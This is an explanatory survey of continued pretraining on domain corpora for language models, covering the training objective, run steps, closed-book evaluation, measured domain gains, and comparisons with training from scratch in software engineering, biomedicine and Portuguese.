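# Continued pretraining on a domain corpus as a way to add knowledge to language models

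## What is continued pretraining on a domain corpus?

Continued pretraining means further training a language model that has already learned from a large and varied body of text. It uses the same prediction task as the original training, but on a domain corpus, a new collection of text that usually comes from one field or organisation, such as clinical papers, court decisions or a company's manuals. The aim is normally for the model to learn the field's vocabulary and facts, so that it can use them without being given the documents.

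Researchers also call the method continual pretraining or domain-adaptive pretraining, the name that Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues used in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020). Some teams also call it "midtraining". As Wolfe (2026) explains in *Notes on Midtraining*, that word more often means a stage that a model's developers plan between general pretraining and post-training, whereas continued pretraining tends to start from a finished model, often one that someone else built.

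### The training objective

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A language model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities. Current models have from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions or more.

Pretraining sets a model's parameters by adjusting them slightly at each position in the training text to make the token that actually follows more probable. The model gains knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict these tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence that names the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that learns to predict "Virginia Woolf" there has learned a fact about literature.

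Continued pretraining minimises the same quantity. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, write it as

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₖ log p_θ(xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ | x₁⁽ⁱ⁾, …, xₖ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here θ stands for the parameters, i runs over the documents and k over the positions in each document. The loss is the sum, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a pharmacology text reads "the antidote to heparin is protamine", and "protamine" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.25, that token contributes −ln 0.25 = 1.39 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.69. At a probability of 1, it would be 0. The formula weights all tokens equally, so "the" counts as much as "protamine".

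Researchers usually report the average loss per token, or its exponential, which is called perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a uniform guess among four tokens. If the probability is always 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model gives every right token a probability of 1.

Encoder models such as BERT, which are mostly used to classify text rather than write it, instead learn to fill in masked tokens using the words on both sides. BERT's training masks 15% of the tokens, and that of its successor ModernBERT masks 30%. Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa, an encoder model first trained on more than 160 gigabytes of English text. After one pass over 7.55 billion tokens of biomedical papers, its loss on unseen biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99, equivalent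 to a drop in perplexity from about 3.7 to 2.7. For news, which RoBERTa's original training text already included, the loss rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16. Some recent models, such as *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), still use the masked objective, but most recent work concerns models that predict the next token.

Both objectives are also used to train models from scratch. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, compared continued pretraining with training from scratch, using the same architectures, objectives and optimisation algorithm for both. The only difference was that training from scratch started with random parameters, while continued pretraining started with those of an existing model.

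### The steps of a run

A developer first chooses a base model or an instruction-tuned model to start from. A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with good responses, which teaches it to answer questions and hold a conversation.

The base model is the more natural match for raw documents, since it has only trained on documents. But turning it into an assistant then requires more training, and Chen, Zhuang and colleagues point out that the developers of the leading open models do not release the data they used for that step. Starting from the instruction-tuned version avoids this problem, but training on plain documents can damage its ability to follow instructions. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of Portuguese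 well-drilling reports, tests a way around this by training the base model and then transferring the resulting parameter changes to the instruction-tuned version. This is possible because the two models have very similar parameters.

Models that have had heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning may be riskier starting points. When Chen, Zhuang and colleagues trained one of them, QwQ-32B, on analog-circuit questions, its score on a circuit benchmark fell from 80.78% to below 75%. However, they trained on question-answer pairs, and the problem does not seem to be general. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open reasoning model with 397 billion parameters, and *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in most of the areas tested.

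The next step is to prepare the corpus, which can shrink it greatly. Peña and Herbold collected 90.8 billion tokens of developers' writing from GitHub, Stack Overflow, Jira and arXiv. Stripping out markup, replacing code blocks with placeholders and dropping non-English documents left 30.9 billion. Deduplication and decontamination reduced that to 18.5 billion. Decontamination removed 516,200 documents that overlapped with the test questions, because otherwise a good score might only reflect leaked answers. They also held back 5% of the documents to monitor the loss on text outside the training set. Thomson's developers kept 200 billion tokens out of more than 19 trillion. Roughly a third of the final mix was their own documents, a third was synthetic text made from those documents, and the rest was replay, which is general text included to protect the model's other abilities.

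Those 200 billion tokens are typical for a large project. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) list eight earlier efforts in medicine, law, mathematics and code, with corpora from about 15 billion to 620 billion tokens. Their own corpus had 1.3 million tokens, closer to what a small organisation might own, and they found that plain continued pretraining did not work well on it.

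The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high, and the model learns little from the same text if it is too low. The best value depends on the model and the data, so developers look for it in short trial runs. Wolfe describes trials of one to ten billion tokens, which take little compute and also show which datasets help at all. For Thomson, the rate with the lowest stable training loss in the trials also produced the strongest final model.

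The learning rate then follows a schedule. Peña and Herbold raised it gradually over the first 5% of steps and then let it decay to a tenth of its peak. Thomson's developers made it fall with the square root of the number of steps, which let them extend the run without changing the schedule, and then lowered it linearly over the last 20%. The schedule also depends on the state of the starting model. The *Climate-ModernBERT* run needed no new warm-up because it began from a checkpoint saved before the original training had lowered its learning rate to almost zero.

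Training then repeats the update described above many times. Each of Thomson's steps covered 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the full corpus took roughly 48,000 steps.

Developers must also decide which parameters to update. Full training updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. The model then uses the sum of the original matrix and the product of the two thin ones. This takes much less memory than full training, and developers can remove the added matrices or attach them to another version of the same model. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) describes using LoRA to train a compressed Gemma model on Apple computers, first on document text and paraphrases of it, then on question-answer pairs.

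The saving may come with weaker learning. Thomson's developers tried LoRA early on, along with lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each reduced the damage to general abilities but weakened domain learning to a similar extent. After the later training stages, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining. The developers therefore updated all the parameters and then merged the result with the earlier model. This is one team's experience with a very large corpus, and it does not rule out LoRA for someone with a few thousand documents and a single machine.

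After continued pretraining, a model usually needs instruction tuning, even if it had some before. Jiang, Sun and colleagues noticed that models lost the question-and-answer format after several passes over raw documents, so they mixed in 64 question-answer pairs to keep it. Commercial pipelines can be longer. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from the open model Kimi-K2.5. According to Wolfe, the training began with continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by a shorter phase with longer sequences, brief supervised training on coding tasks, and then reinforcement learning. Testing comes last, though most teams also test saved copies during training.

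### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs is the method most similar to continued pretraining. The computation is almost identical, except that in supervised fine-tuning only the answer tokens count towards the loss. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), continued pretraining determines what a model knows, and instruction tuning determines how it responds.

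This division is useful but too simple, because fine-tuning can also teach facts. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues turned 20 textbooks into 112.65 million tokens of question-answer material and found that training on it taught circuit knowledge well. Training on the textbooks' raw text first improved accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, though the raw text came to just 7.26 million tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about large corpora. Fine-tuning cannot easily cover a whole collection, however, because, as *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) points out, the training questions cover only some of the facts in the documents.

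Retrieval uses a search system to find documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input with the question, without changing its parameters. To correct an outdated fact, one replaces a document, whereas a continually pretrained model needs more training. The two methods are easy to combine, because a model with domain training can still receive documents.

Knowledge editing methods typically insert or change one statement at a time, written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as who heads a company. Some try to locate the parameters that hold the old fact and rewrite only those. Continued pretraining instead trains the model on whole documents, and nobody has to list the facts beforehand.

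### Closed-book and open-book tests

A closed-book test gives the model only a question, so a correct answer has to come from its parameters. An open-book test also supplies a relevant text. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses both tests on a small model called nanochat. The text in the open-book test is about 200 words surrounding the answer, taken from the model's pretraining data. An open-book answer requires little beyond reading, so the gap between the two scores roughly measures how much the model failed to store or cannot recall.

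Questions in a closed-book test have to make sense without the text. Yang and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about 265 articles and short books. Many asked something like "what does the author think?", so they added the title and author to each question. Researchers also have to make sure that the model didn't already know the answers. For this reason, *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of which were too recent to be in the training data of its model, Llama-2.

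A low loss on a corpus does not by itself mean that the model can use the knowledge in it. In one experiment, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 repeatedly on 256 articles about films until the perplexity on those articles reached 1, meaning the model could predict practically every token. Without access to the articles, it answered 27.6% of questions about them correctly, up from 9.5% before training, and instruction tuning raised the score to 30.3%. The original model had scored 72.2% when given the relevant article. Llama-2 is an old model, and later training methods do better. Accuracy did rise as perplexity fell, but perplexity gave little indication of how high accuracy would get.

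The training loss measures how well a model predicts a document's text in its original order, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model can use the document's facts in other ways. For example, the article on the film *Oppenheimer* mentions that "editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the title. A model can learn to complete that sentence perfectly and still fail to answer "who edited *Oppenheimer*?" Researchers distinguish memorisation, the ability to reproduce a text, from extraction, the ability to use its facts when asked in another form.

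An average loss also doesn't show where an improvement came from. Domain text is full of stock phrases and formatting, and a model can lower its loss by predicting those better without learning any new facts. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident model that is sometimes wrong can also score better than a less confident one that is right more often. Suppose model A gives the right token a probability of 0.99 on eight of ten tokens, and on the other two gives it 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. Model B gives the right token 0.55 every time. A's perplexity is about 1.2 and B's is about 1.8, so A scores much better even though its top choice is wrong twice and B's is always right.

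Judgements of a model's answers, like its loss, can improve before the model has learned much of the content. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help*, trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on German medical text and tested 18 saved copies of each. A judge model's preference for the trained models' answers over the original models' reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Only six of the models could be compared directly, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the exact ratio means little. But scores for clarity and engagement levelled off early while those for factual accuracy kept rising to the end of training, which suggests that the models learned the style of medical text well before its content.

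## How much does a model gain in the domain, and on what does the gain depend?

Continued pretraining has raised scores on domain tests by zero to about twelve points, and on small corpora it has sometimes made models worse. The modern form of the method dates from 2020, when Gururangan and colleagues trained separate copies of the encoder model RoBERTa on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. Each copy made one pass over its corpus, which held between 2.1 and 8.1 billion tokens. Loss on unseen text fell from 1.63 to 1.34 for computer science and from 2.10 to 1.93 for reviews, in addition to the fall for biomedical papers described earlier. Loss did not fall for news.

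### Eight classification tasks

A lower loss does not necessarily make a model more useful, so the researchers also trained each copy on labelled examples of two classification tasks from its domain. Each score below is the average F1 over five random seeds. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the cases that belong under a label and rarely applies the label to others.

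| Task | Original RoBERTa | After its own domain | After an unrelated domain | After the task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Biomedical: roles of sentences in trial abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
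| News: extreme partisanship | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News: topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Reviews: film sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Five of the eight tasks gained less than two points from domain training. The largest gain was 12.4 points, on classifying the purpose of citations, but that test set has only 139 examples, and the original model's score varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 5.8). On the 114 development examples, the gain was only 1.9 points, so the real improvement is probably well below 12.

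To check whether any extra training would help, the researchers tested each copy of the model on tasks from a different domain. They tested the computer science copy on the news tasks, the biomedical copy on the review tasks, the news copy on the computer science tasks and the review copy on the biomedical tasks. Five of the eight scores fell below the original model's and one stayed level. The two computer science scores improved, but by less than they did after training on computer science papers. The gains therefore depend on the subject of the corpus, not only on longer training.

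To predict where domain training would help, Gururangan and colleagues compared vocabularies. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample of each domain, leaving out words such as "the", and measured how many words each pair of domains shared. Nobody had released RoBERTa's original training text, so they sampled similar sources instead. News and reviews shared many words with that sample, while biomedical and computer science papers shared far fewer. As the overlap suggested, computer science gained the most from domain training, but biomedicine gained barely more than reviews did.

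The gain depends more clearly on the amount of labelled data. Scores rose by an average of 5.0 points on the four tasks with fewer than 5,000 labelled examples, and by 0.6 points on the four with 18,000 or more. Without the noisy citation task, the average gain on the tasks with few examples was still 2.5 points. A model with plenty of labelled examples can apparently learn much of what it needs from them.

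### Training on the task's own text

The same researchers tried a variant that needs less compute, called task-adaptive pretraining. The model trains only on the text of the task's training examples, without their labels, going over it 100 times with different words masked each time. This beat domain training on five of the eight tasks. Domain training followed by task-adaptive pretraining gave the best score on seven tasks and came within half a point of the best on the eighth. In a biomedical test with only 500 labelled examples, task-adaptive pretraining was nearly 60 times faster than domain training and needed 80 kilobytes of text instead of 47 gigabytes.

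The drawback of continued pretraining on one task's text is that it fits the model to that task. A model further pretrained on the text of trial abstracts scored 80.4 on a task about relations between chemicals and proteins, compared with 81.9 for the original model, even though both tasks are biomedical.

For each sentence in the task, the researchers added the 500 most similar sentences from a sample of the domain corpus. In the test with 500 labelled examples, this selected text gave most of the gain of the full corpus with far less text. Its 24 megabytes raised the score from 79.3 to 81.7, while the full 47 gigabytes raised it to 82.5.

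### Corpus size in generative models

Each of these eight tasks requires the model to label a text, so they mostly test how well it reads the language of the domain. Developers usually want a generative model to supply facts as well. Meta had an early success in 2023 with Code Llama, which it built by training Llama 2 further on 500 billion tokens of code. Code Llama's 7-billion-parameter version matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on coding benchmarks, as Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) recount in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*.

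Small corpora have done much worse. In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024), Yıldız, Ravichandran and colleagues trained models on 159 domains one after another, using Wikipedia categories and academic fields that totaled 6.6 billion tokens. Every size of GPT-2, a 2019 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ended with lower perplexity on these domains than it started with. Llama2-7B ended with higher perplexity, and it usually got worse even when trained on one domain alone. It rarely improved on domains smaller than 75 megabytes, roughly 15 million tokens.

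The researchers argue that the corpus was too small to adapt Llama2-7B, which had already seen 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 9 billion for GPT-2. That is probably only part of the explanation. Llama2-7B fell to chance level on benchmark tasks after its first domain, which looks more like damage than the effect of having too little to learn from. The run used batches of 16 sequences and an automatically chosen learning rate, which may not have suited the model.

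Runs with billions of tokens have gone better. In *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's combined benchmark score rose from 29.5 to 34.5 after training on about 80 billion tokens of Portuguese text. Training instead on only the educational and scientific part of that corpus raised the score to 36.3 with a fifth of the computation. Much larger models, such as Thomson, can also gain.

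### Model size

Malaquias Junior and colleagues expected specialisation to matter less as models grow, because a large model should have room for both general and specialised knowledge. They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used a classifier to select 8.4 billion tokens of legal text from a Portuguese web corpus of 58 billion tokens. Every model trained on about 58.7 billion tokens, which meant one pass over the whole web corpus for the general models and seven passes over the legal text for the legal models.

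The researchers tested each model on 478 questions from the 2023 and 2024 Brazilian bar exams and scored it by its perplexity on the correct answer letter. The legal models beat the general ones at every size, and the gap did not widen or narrow with size.

The larger legal models were also more efficient. The smallest needed 33.6 billion tokens to reach its best score, or four passes over the legal text, while the largest needed 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes. The general models needed about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, nearly the full run. That was 1.6 times as many as the legal model needed at the smallest size and 4.3 times as many at the largest.

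The legal models' advantage seems to come from the legal content, not just from the classifier picking better-written pages, because the general models did better on recent Portuguese exams in other subjects. The evidence is still narrow, covering four model sizes and one web corpus. The researchers also used the exam questions to choose each model's best checkpoint, which inflates the scores of both the legal and general models.

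Yıldız and colleagues found that smaller GPT-2 models generally improved most, although the larger ones always had the lowest perplexity. This is compatible with the legal result because the two studies made different comparisons. Yıldız and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, and a weak model has more room to improve, whereas Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared two ways of using the same training budget. Size may still affect how much a model gains from a narrow corpus, since the educational text that helped the 7-billion-parameter Curió model gave a 1.1-billion-parameter version no advantage over the full corpus (14.1 against 14.6).

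### The order and similarity of domains

Yıldız and colleagues trained models on 159 domains in sequence, either with similar fields next to each other or in shuffled order. The shuffled order led to less forgetting and lower final perplexity across the domains.

Models specialised better when similar domains followed one another in training. Larger models finished each domain with a lower perplexity on it. Before seeing any astrophysics, models did best on it right after training on physics, so training on physics first may help someone who wants an astrophysics model. Training on later domains also improved performance on earlier ones, but this benefit faded after about 40 domains. Training one model through the sequence worked better than training a fresh copy on each domain separately.

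Training on text from another domain can also hurt performance. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) reports mixed results from such training. The researchers attribute the variation to how similar the training text and the task are, which they measure by comparing the short word sequences in each.

### How new facts take shape inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model as it learns. They trained small models, including GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, city, university, major and employer. At intervals, they looked for the "knowledge circuit", a small set of connections between the model's components that could reproduce more than 70% of the full model's performance on its own. To find it, they estimated how much each connection contributed to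 the right answer and kept the top 8,000 in the smallest GPT-2 and the top 50,000 in Phi-1.5.

The models learned new facts more easily about subjects they already knew something about than about completely unfamiliar ones, and they learned frequent facts better than rare ones. The connections in their circuits changed quickly at first, then settled after seven passes in the smallest GPT-2 and after one in Phi-1.5. From then on, the models mainly got better at using those connections.

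The middle and deep layers changed first. They extract the requested attribute, such as a person's employer, from the model's internal representation of that person. The shallow layers, which build the representation from the name, improved later. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Zucchet and colleagues found a similar sequence in 2025, in which circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat and performance then rose quickly.

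Learning was much less orderly in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026), which trained three instruction-tuned models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages. Perplexity kept falling, but the models repeatedly learned facts and lost them again. Recall in OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from about 41% to a peak of 49% after two passes, then declined. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 passes on the 100 most relevant pages reached 37–38% recall within five passes, then fell to 20–23%, below its starting level of about 30%. After one pass, that model's circuit for naming a country's head of state had lost most of its original connections.

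The best predictor of learning was how often a person or place appeared in the original pretraining text. The models learned little about the less common people and places, although each appeared in at least 1,000 documents.

The training method may explain part of this instability. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA to change only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, but the shallow layers that store details about a subject do so mostly in the feed-forward network. Their results are a reason for caution about light training on a small corpus, but weaker evidence about full training on billions of tokens.

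### What predicts a large gain

The further a corpus is from the original training text, the more the loss tends to change. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, describe the loss during continued pretraining as

L(t) = L_base(t) + B · (1 − (1 + E · S)^−β)

L_base is the loss the model would have reached if its general training had continued. S is the sum of the learning rates over all the new steps, and B, E and β are constants fitted to the data. The second term starts at zero and approaches B. B is negative for domain text, where the loss falls, and positive for general text. If β were 1, half of the shift would be complete when E · S reached 1, and 90% when it reached 9. Legal documents shifted the loss more sharply than a corpus closer to the original web text did. The shift was the same for models from 106 million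 to 1.7 billion parameters.

The gain also depends on the starting checkpoint. Models adapted better if their original training had stopped before the learning rate fell to nearly zero, so Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of open models release a checkpoint from before that point.

More domain text generally helps. When Yıldız and colleagues limited every domain to 100,000 tokens, results got worse in almost all domains. The corpus also has to be relevant to the task. The medium-sized GPT-2 got worse at arithmetic while it trained on Wikipedia domains, then recovered when it trained on scientific papers. Its general knowledge improved during the Wikipedia training, then fell below the original model's level during training on the papers.

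Facts can be harder to learn from a corpus unlike the original training text, however, because models learn less easily about unfamiliar subjects. A company's maintenance manuals may be unlike anything a model was trained on, so its loss on them could fall a long way. But if the manuals mention each part only once or twice, the model may learn how they are written without learning which part fits which machine.

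## Is it better than training a domain model from scratch?

Continued pretraining usually gives a better model for the same money, because somebody else has already paid for the general training. A model trained from scratch has to learn grammar and everyday facts from the domain corpus as well as specialist facts. However, training from scratch lets the developer choose a tokenizer that suits the field and use every update on domain text.

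### A comparison on software-engineering text

The most detailed recent comparison is the July 2026 study by Peña and Herbold. They trained 12 models both from scratch and by continued pretraining on their 18.5-billion-token corpus of developers' writing. The models had 108 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Six were encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT in two sizes each) and six were generative (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3.2). Peña and Herbold also continued pretraining four code models, but they didn't train those from scratch because the corpus contained no code.

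A fair comparison has to control how much training each model gets, and the researchers did this in two ways. Under the equal-token budget, every model trained on 3.3 billion tokens, the amount BERT originally trained on. Under the equal-compute budget, larger models got fewer tokens, according to a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

In the formula C = 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is there because predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The reference was the compute used to train BERT's large version originally, or 6 × 303.4 million × 3.3 billion ≈ 6.01 × 10¹⁸ operations. With that much compute, the smallest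 GPT-2 could train on 11.8 billion tokens, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama on only 355 million.

Neither budget includes the original training of the existing models. This makes sense for a developer who can download them for free, but the continued models had far more training in total.

The study tested domain performance on 20 tasks from SELU, a benchmark built on software-engineering text. These included deciding whether an issue reports a bug, whether a comment is rude, and how much work a job will take. The general test was SuperGLUE, whose seven tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers trained a copy of every model on labelled examples of each task and averaged the scores. The table shows how many points the scores changed from the existing model's after 3.3 billion tokens of training.

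| Model | Parameters | Domain, continued | Domain, from scratch | General, continued | General, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 108M | +1.4 | −6.4 | −4.1 | −10.7 |
| BERT large | 334M | +6.9 | −41.6 | +0.1 | −12.5 |
| RoBERTa base | 125M | +1.9 | −0.5 | −4.6 | −11.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 355M | +9.4 | −36.6 | −2.0 | −21.1 |
| ModernBERT base | 150M | +2.5 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
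| ModernBERT large | 396M | −3.4 | −0.8 | −5.6 | −11.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 124M | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | +1.5 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | −0.8 | −6.0 | −0.7 | −6.5 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1.6B | −0.9 | −4.7 | +1.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B | −0.1 | −3.9 | +1.2 | −11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | −0.3 | −8.1 | +0.3 | −20.5 |

On the domain tasks, continued pretraining raised the existing models' scores by an average of 1.5 points, while models trained from scratch scored an average of 9.4 points below the existing models. On general language, continued pretraining lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points, and the models trained from scratch averaged 9.8 points below the existing models.

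The gains from continued pretraining were mostly inconclusive. The researchers called a difference decisive if a Bayesian test of how consistently scores moved across tasks gave it a probability of at least 95%. Over both budgets, only two of the 32 domain comparisons between a continued model and its original were decisive. Of the 24 comparisons with training from scratch, 16 were decisive, and all 16 favoured the existing model. Using the existing model unchanged was therefore a strong option too. Peña and Herbold suspect that many of these models had already been trained on GitHub and Stack Overflow text, which would leave little to gain. Continued pretraining helped more where the existing model was weak, as with StarCoder2 7B, a code model that gained 7.3 points.

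Much of the 9.4-point average loss from training from scratch comes from two failed runs, BERT large and RoBERTa large, which scored only about 21 on the domain tasks. Without them, the average loss is about 3.5 points. The same two models account for most of the gain from continued pretraining, because their existing versions were the weakest of the 12. When both are excluded, that gain shrinks to 0.2 points, and the gap between the two methods falls from about 11 points to under 4.

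A shortage of text probably didn't cause these failures, since GPT-2 medium and ModernBERT large are about as big and saw the same number of tokens, yet lost only 2.8 and 0.8 points. The learning rate is a likelier cause. Every run peaked at 10⁻⁵, a normal rate for continued pretraining, where small updates help preserve what the model already knows. Training from scratch often uses much higher rates. PubMedBERT, the biomedical model discussed below, peaked at 6 × 10⁻⁴, though its batches were 64 times larger, which allows larger updates. Peña and Herbold kept the settings the same so the runs would be comparable, and they acknowledge that no single setting suits every model. Because they also ran each experiment only once, the study probably overstates how badly training from scratch does.

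With enough text, small models trained from scratch nearly matched the existing ones. The four smallest scored an average of 2.1 points below them after 3.3 billion tokens, but only 0.15 below after the 9 to 12 billion tokens that the equal-compute budget allowed. Continued pretraining on those larger amounts was still better, with a gain of 2.1 points. For large models, the equal-compute budget allowed less text, and the results were worse. GPT-2 xl trained from scratch scored 4.7 points below the existing model after 3.3 billion tokens and 11.2 below when equal compute limited it to 679 million.

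### The biomedical case for starting from scratch

The best-known evidence for training from scratch comes from biomedicine. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), Microsoft researchers Gu, Tinn and colleagues argued that general text helps when a field has little text of its own. Biomedicine has plenty, since PubMed, the main index of its literature, held more than 30 million abstracts and was growing by over a million a year. They argued that general text might even do harm, because it leaves the parameters at a poor starting point for biomedical text, which later training may not fully correct.

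PubMedBERT, an encoder with about 100 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 14 million abstracts. It was compared with other encoders on 13 datasets, which covered tasks such as finding the names of genes and drugs in a text and deciding how two substances interact. Averaged over six types of task, PubMedBERT scored 81.16, while BioBERT (2019), which continued BERT's pretraining on biomedical papers, scored 80.34. The original BERT scored about 76, so continued pretraining achieved most of the improvement that training from scratch did.

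More than half of PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT comes from one sentence-similarity task with only 20 test pairs. Its gains of 1.1 to 1.6 points on three datasets about relations between drugs, proteins, genes and diseases are better evidence, because two of them have thousands of test examples.

The result also depends on who pays for the general training. Gu and colleagues compared four ways of spending compute:

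| Training text | Vocabulary | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then PubMed (BioBERT) | General | Full | 80.34 |
| General, then PubMed | PubMed | Full | 80.03 |
| PubMed only | PubMed | Half | 80.23 |
| PubMed only | PubMed | Full | 81.16 |

"Full" here means twice the compute of BERT's original training, so the models that started on general text used half of it there. When that half is counted, training only on PubMed is better by about a point. Anyone who downloads BERT can skip that half, so for them the right comparison is with the half-compute run, and the methods tie. Peña and Herbold left out the compute used on general text, which is one reason the two studies seem to disagree.

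Gu and colleagues attributed much of PubMedBERT's advantage to its vocabulary, the set of tokens its tokenizer can use. BERT's vocabulary, which came from Wikipedia and books, splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four pieces (na-lo-xon-e) and "acetyltransferase" into seven. PubMedBERT has a single token for each. The researchers argue that BERT has to use some of its capacity to put such fragments together. The fragments also make inputs longer. Examples from a dataset on drug interactions averaged 106 tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 76 with PubMedBERT's. In one question-answering dataset the averages were 702 and 541, and these models accept at most 512 tokens at a time.

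But the four runs don't show that vocabulary was the main cause. When the researchers kept the general training and switched to PubMed's vocabulary, the score was no better than BioBERT's. The advantage appeared only when they also used all the training compute on PubMed.

A similar comparison in French favoured continued pretraining. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that DrBERT was trained from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text, while CamemBERT-bio continued from a general French model on a smaller corpus and achieved competitive results at a fraction of the cost.

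### Large generative models

A more recent argument for starting from scratch is that continued pretraining can reduce a model's general ability. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical model with 14 billion parameters built by the Chinese company Baichuan. In preliminary experiments, its developers found it hard to improve the medical ability of well-trained base models without losing general ability. This was especially true of models that had been through annealing, the final phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls close to zero. The developers concluded that adding more medical text or adjusting the learning rate might not solve the problem. They give no figures for these experiments, so it is hard to judge how large the losses were or how many remedies they tried.

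Baichuan trained its own model on 20 trillion tokens, most of them general. The developers began raising the medical share after 12 trillion tokens and saved the most complex and specialised material for the last 2 trillion, so the run was closer to early mixing than to training on a domain corpus alone. The finished model averaged 72.2 on a set of mostly medical benchmarks, against 65.4 for Qwen2.5-14B, a general model of the same size, and 70.5 for a Qwen model five times larger. Some of that lead must come from the later medical instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers also report no model made by continued pretraining for comparison.

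The results of Wang and colleagues support this observation but suggest continuing from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, which takes less compute than starting from scratch and keeps the general training. Thomson's gains suggest that continuing from even a finished model can work, at least with merging afterwards.

The clearest direct comparison in a generative model involves a new language instead of a new subject. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, after it had trained on a trillion tokens of English text. They continued its pretraining on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages and trained a model with the same architecture from scratch on the same pages. They tested both on Poeta, a set of 14 tasks in Portuguese that includes school-leaving exam questions,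 where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| From scratch, 120 billion Portuguese tokens | 11.7 |
| From scratch, the same text twice | 14.9 |
| 1 trillion English tokens only | 17.4 |
| 2 trillion English tokens only | 20.9 |
| 1 trillion English tokens, then 120 billion Portuguese | 27.1 |

The models trained only on Portuguese did worse at Portuguese tasks than a model trained only on English. Poor training settings probably don't explain this. Almeida and colleagues gave the model trained from scratch a peak learning rate ten times higher than the continued model's. Tucano, a Portuguese model of similar size that another team trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, also scored 14.9. Continuing to train the English model on Portuguese text added 9.7 points, while continuing on eight times as much English added only 3.5.

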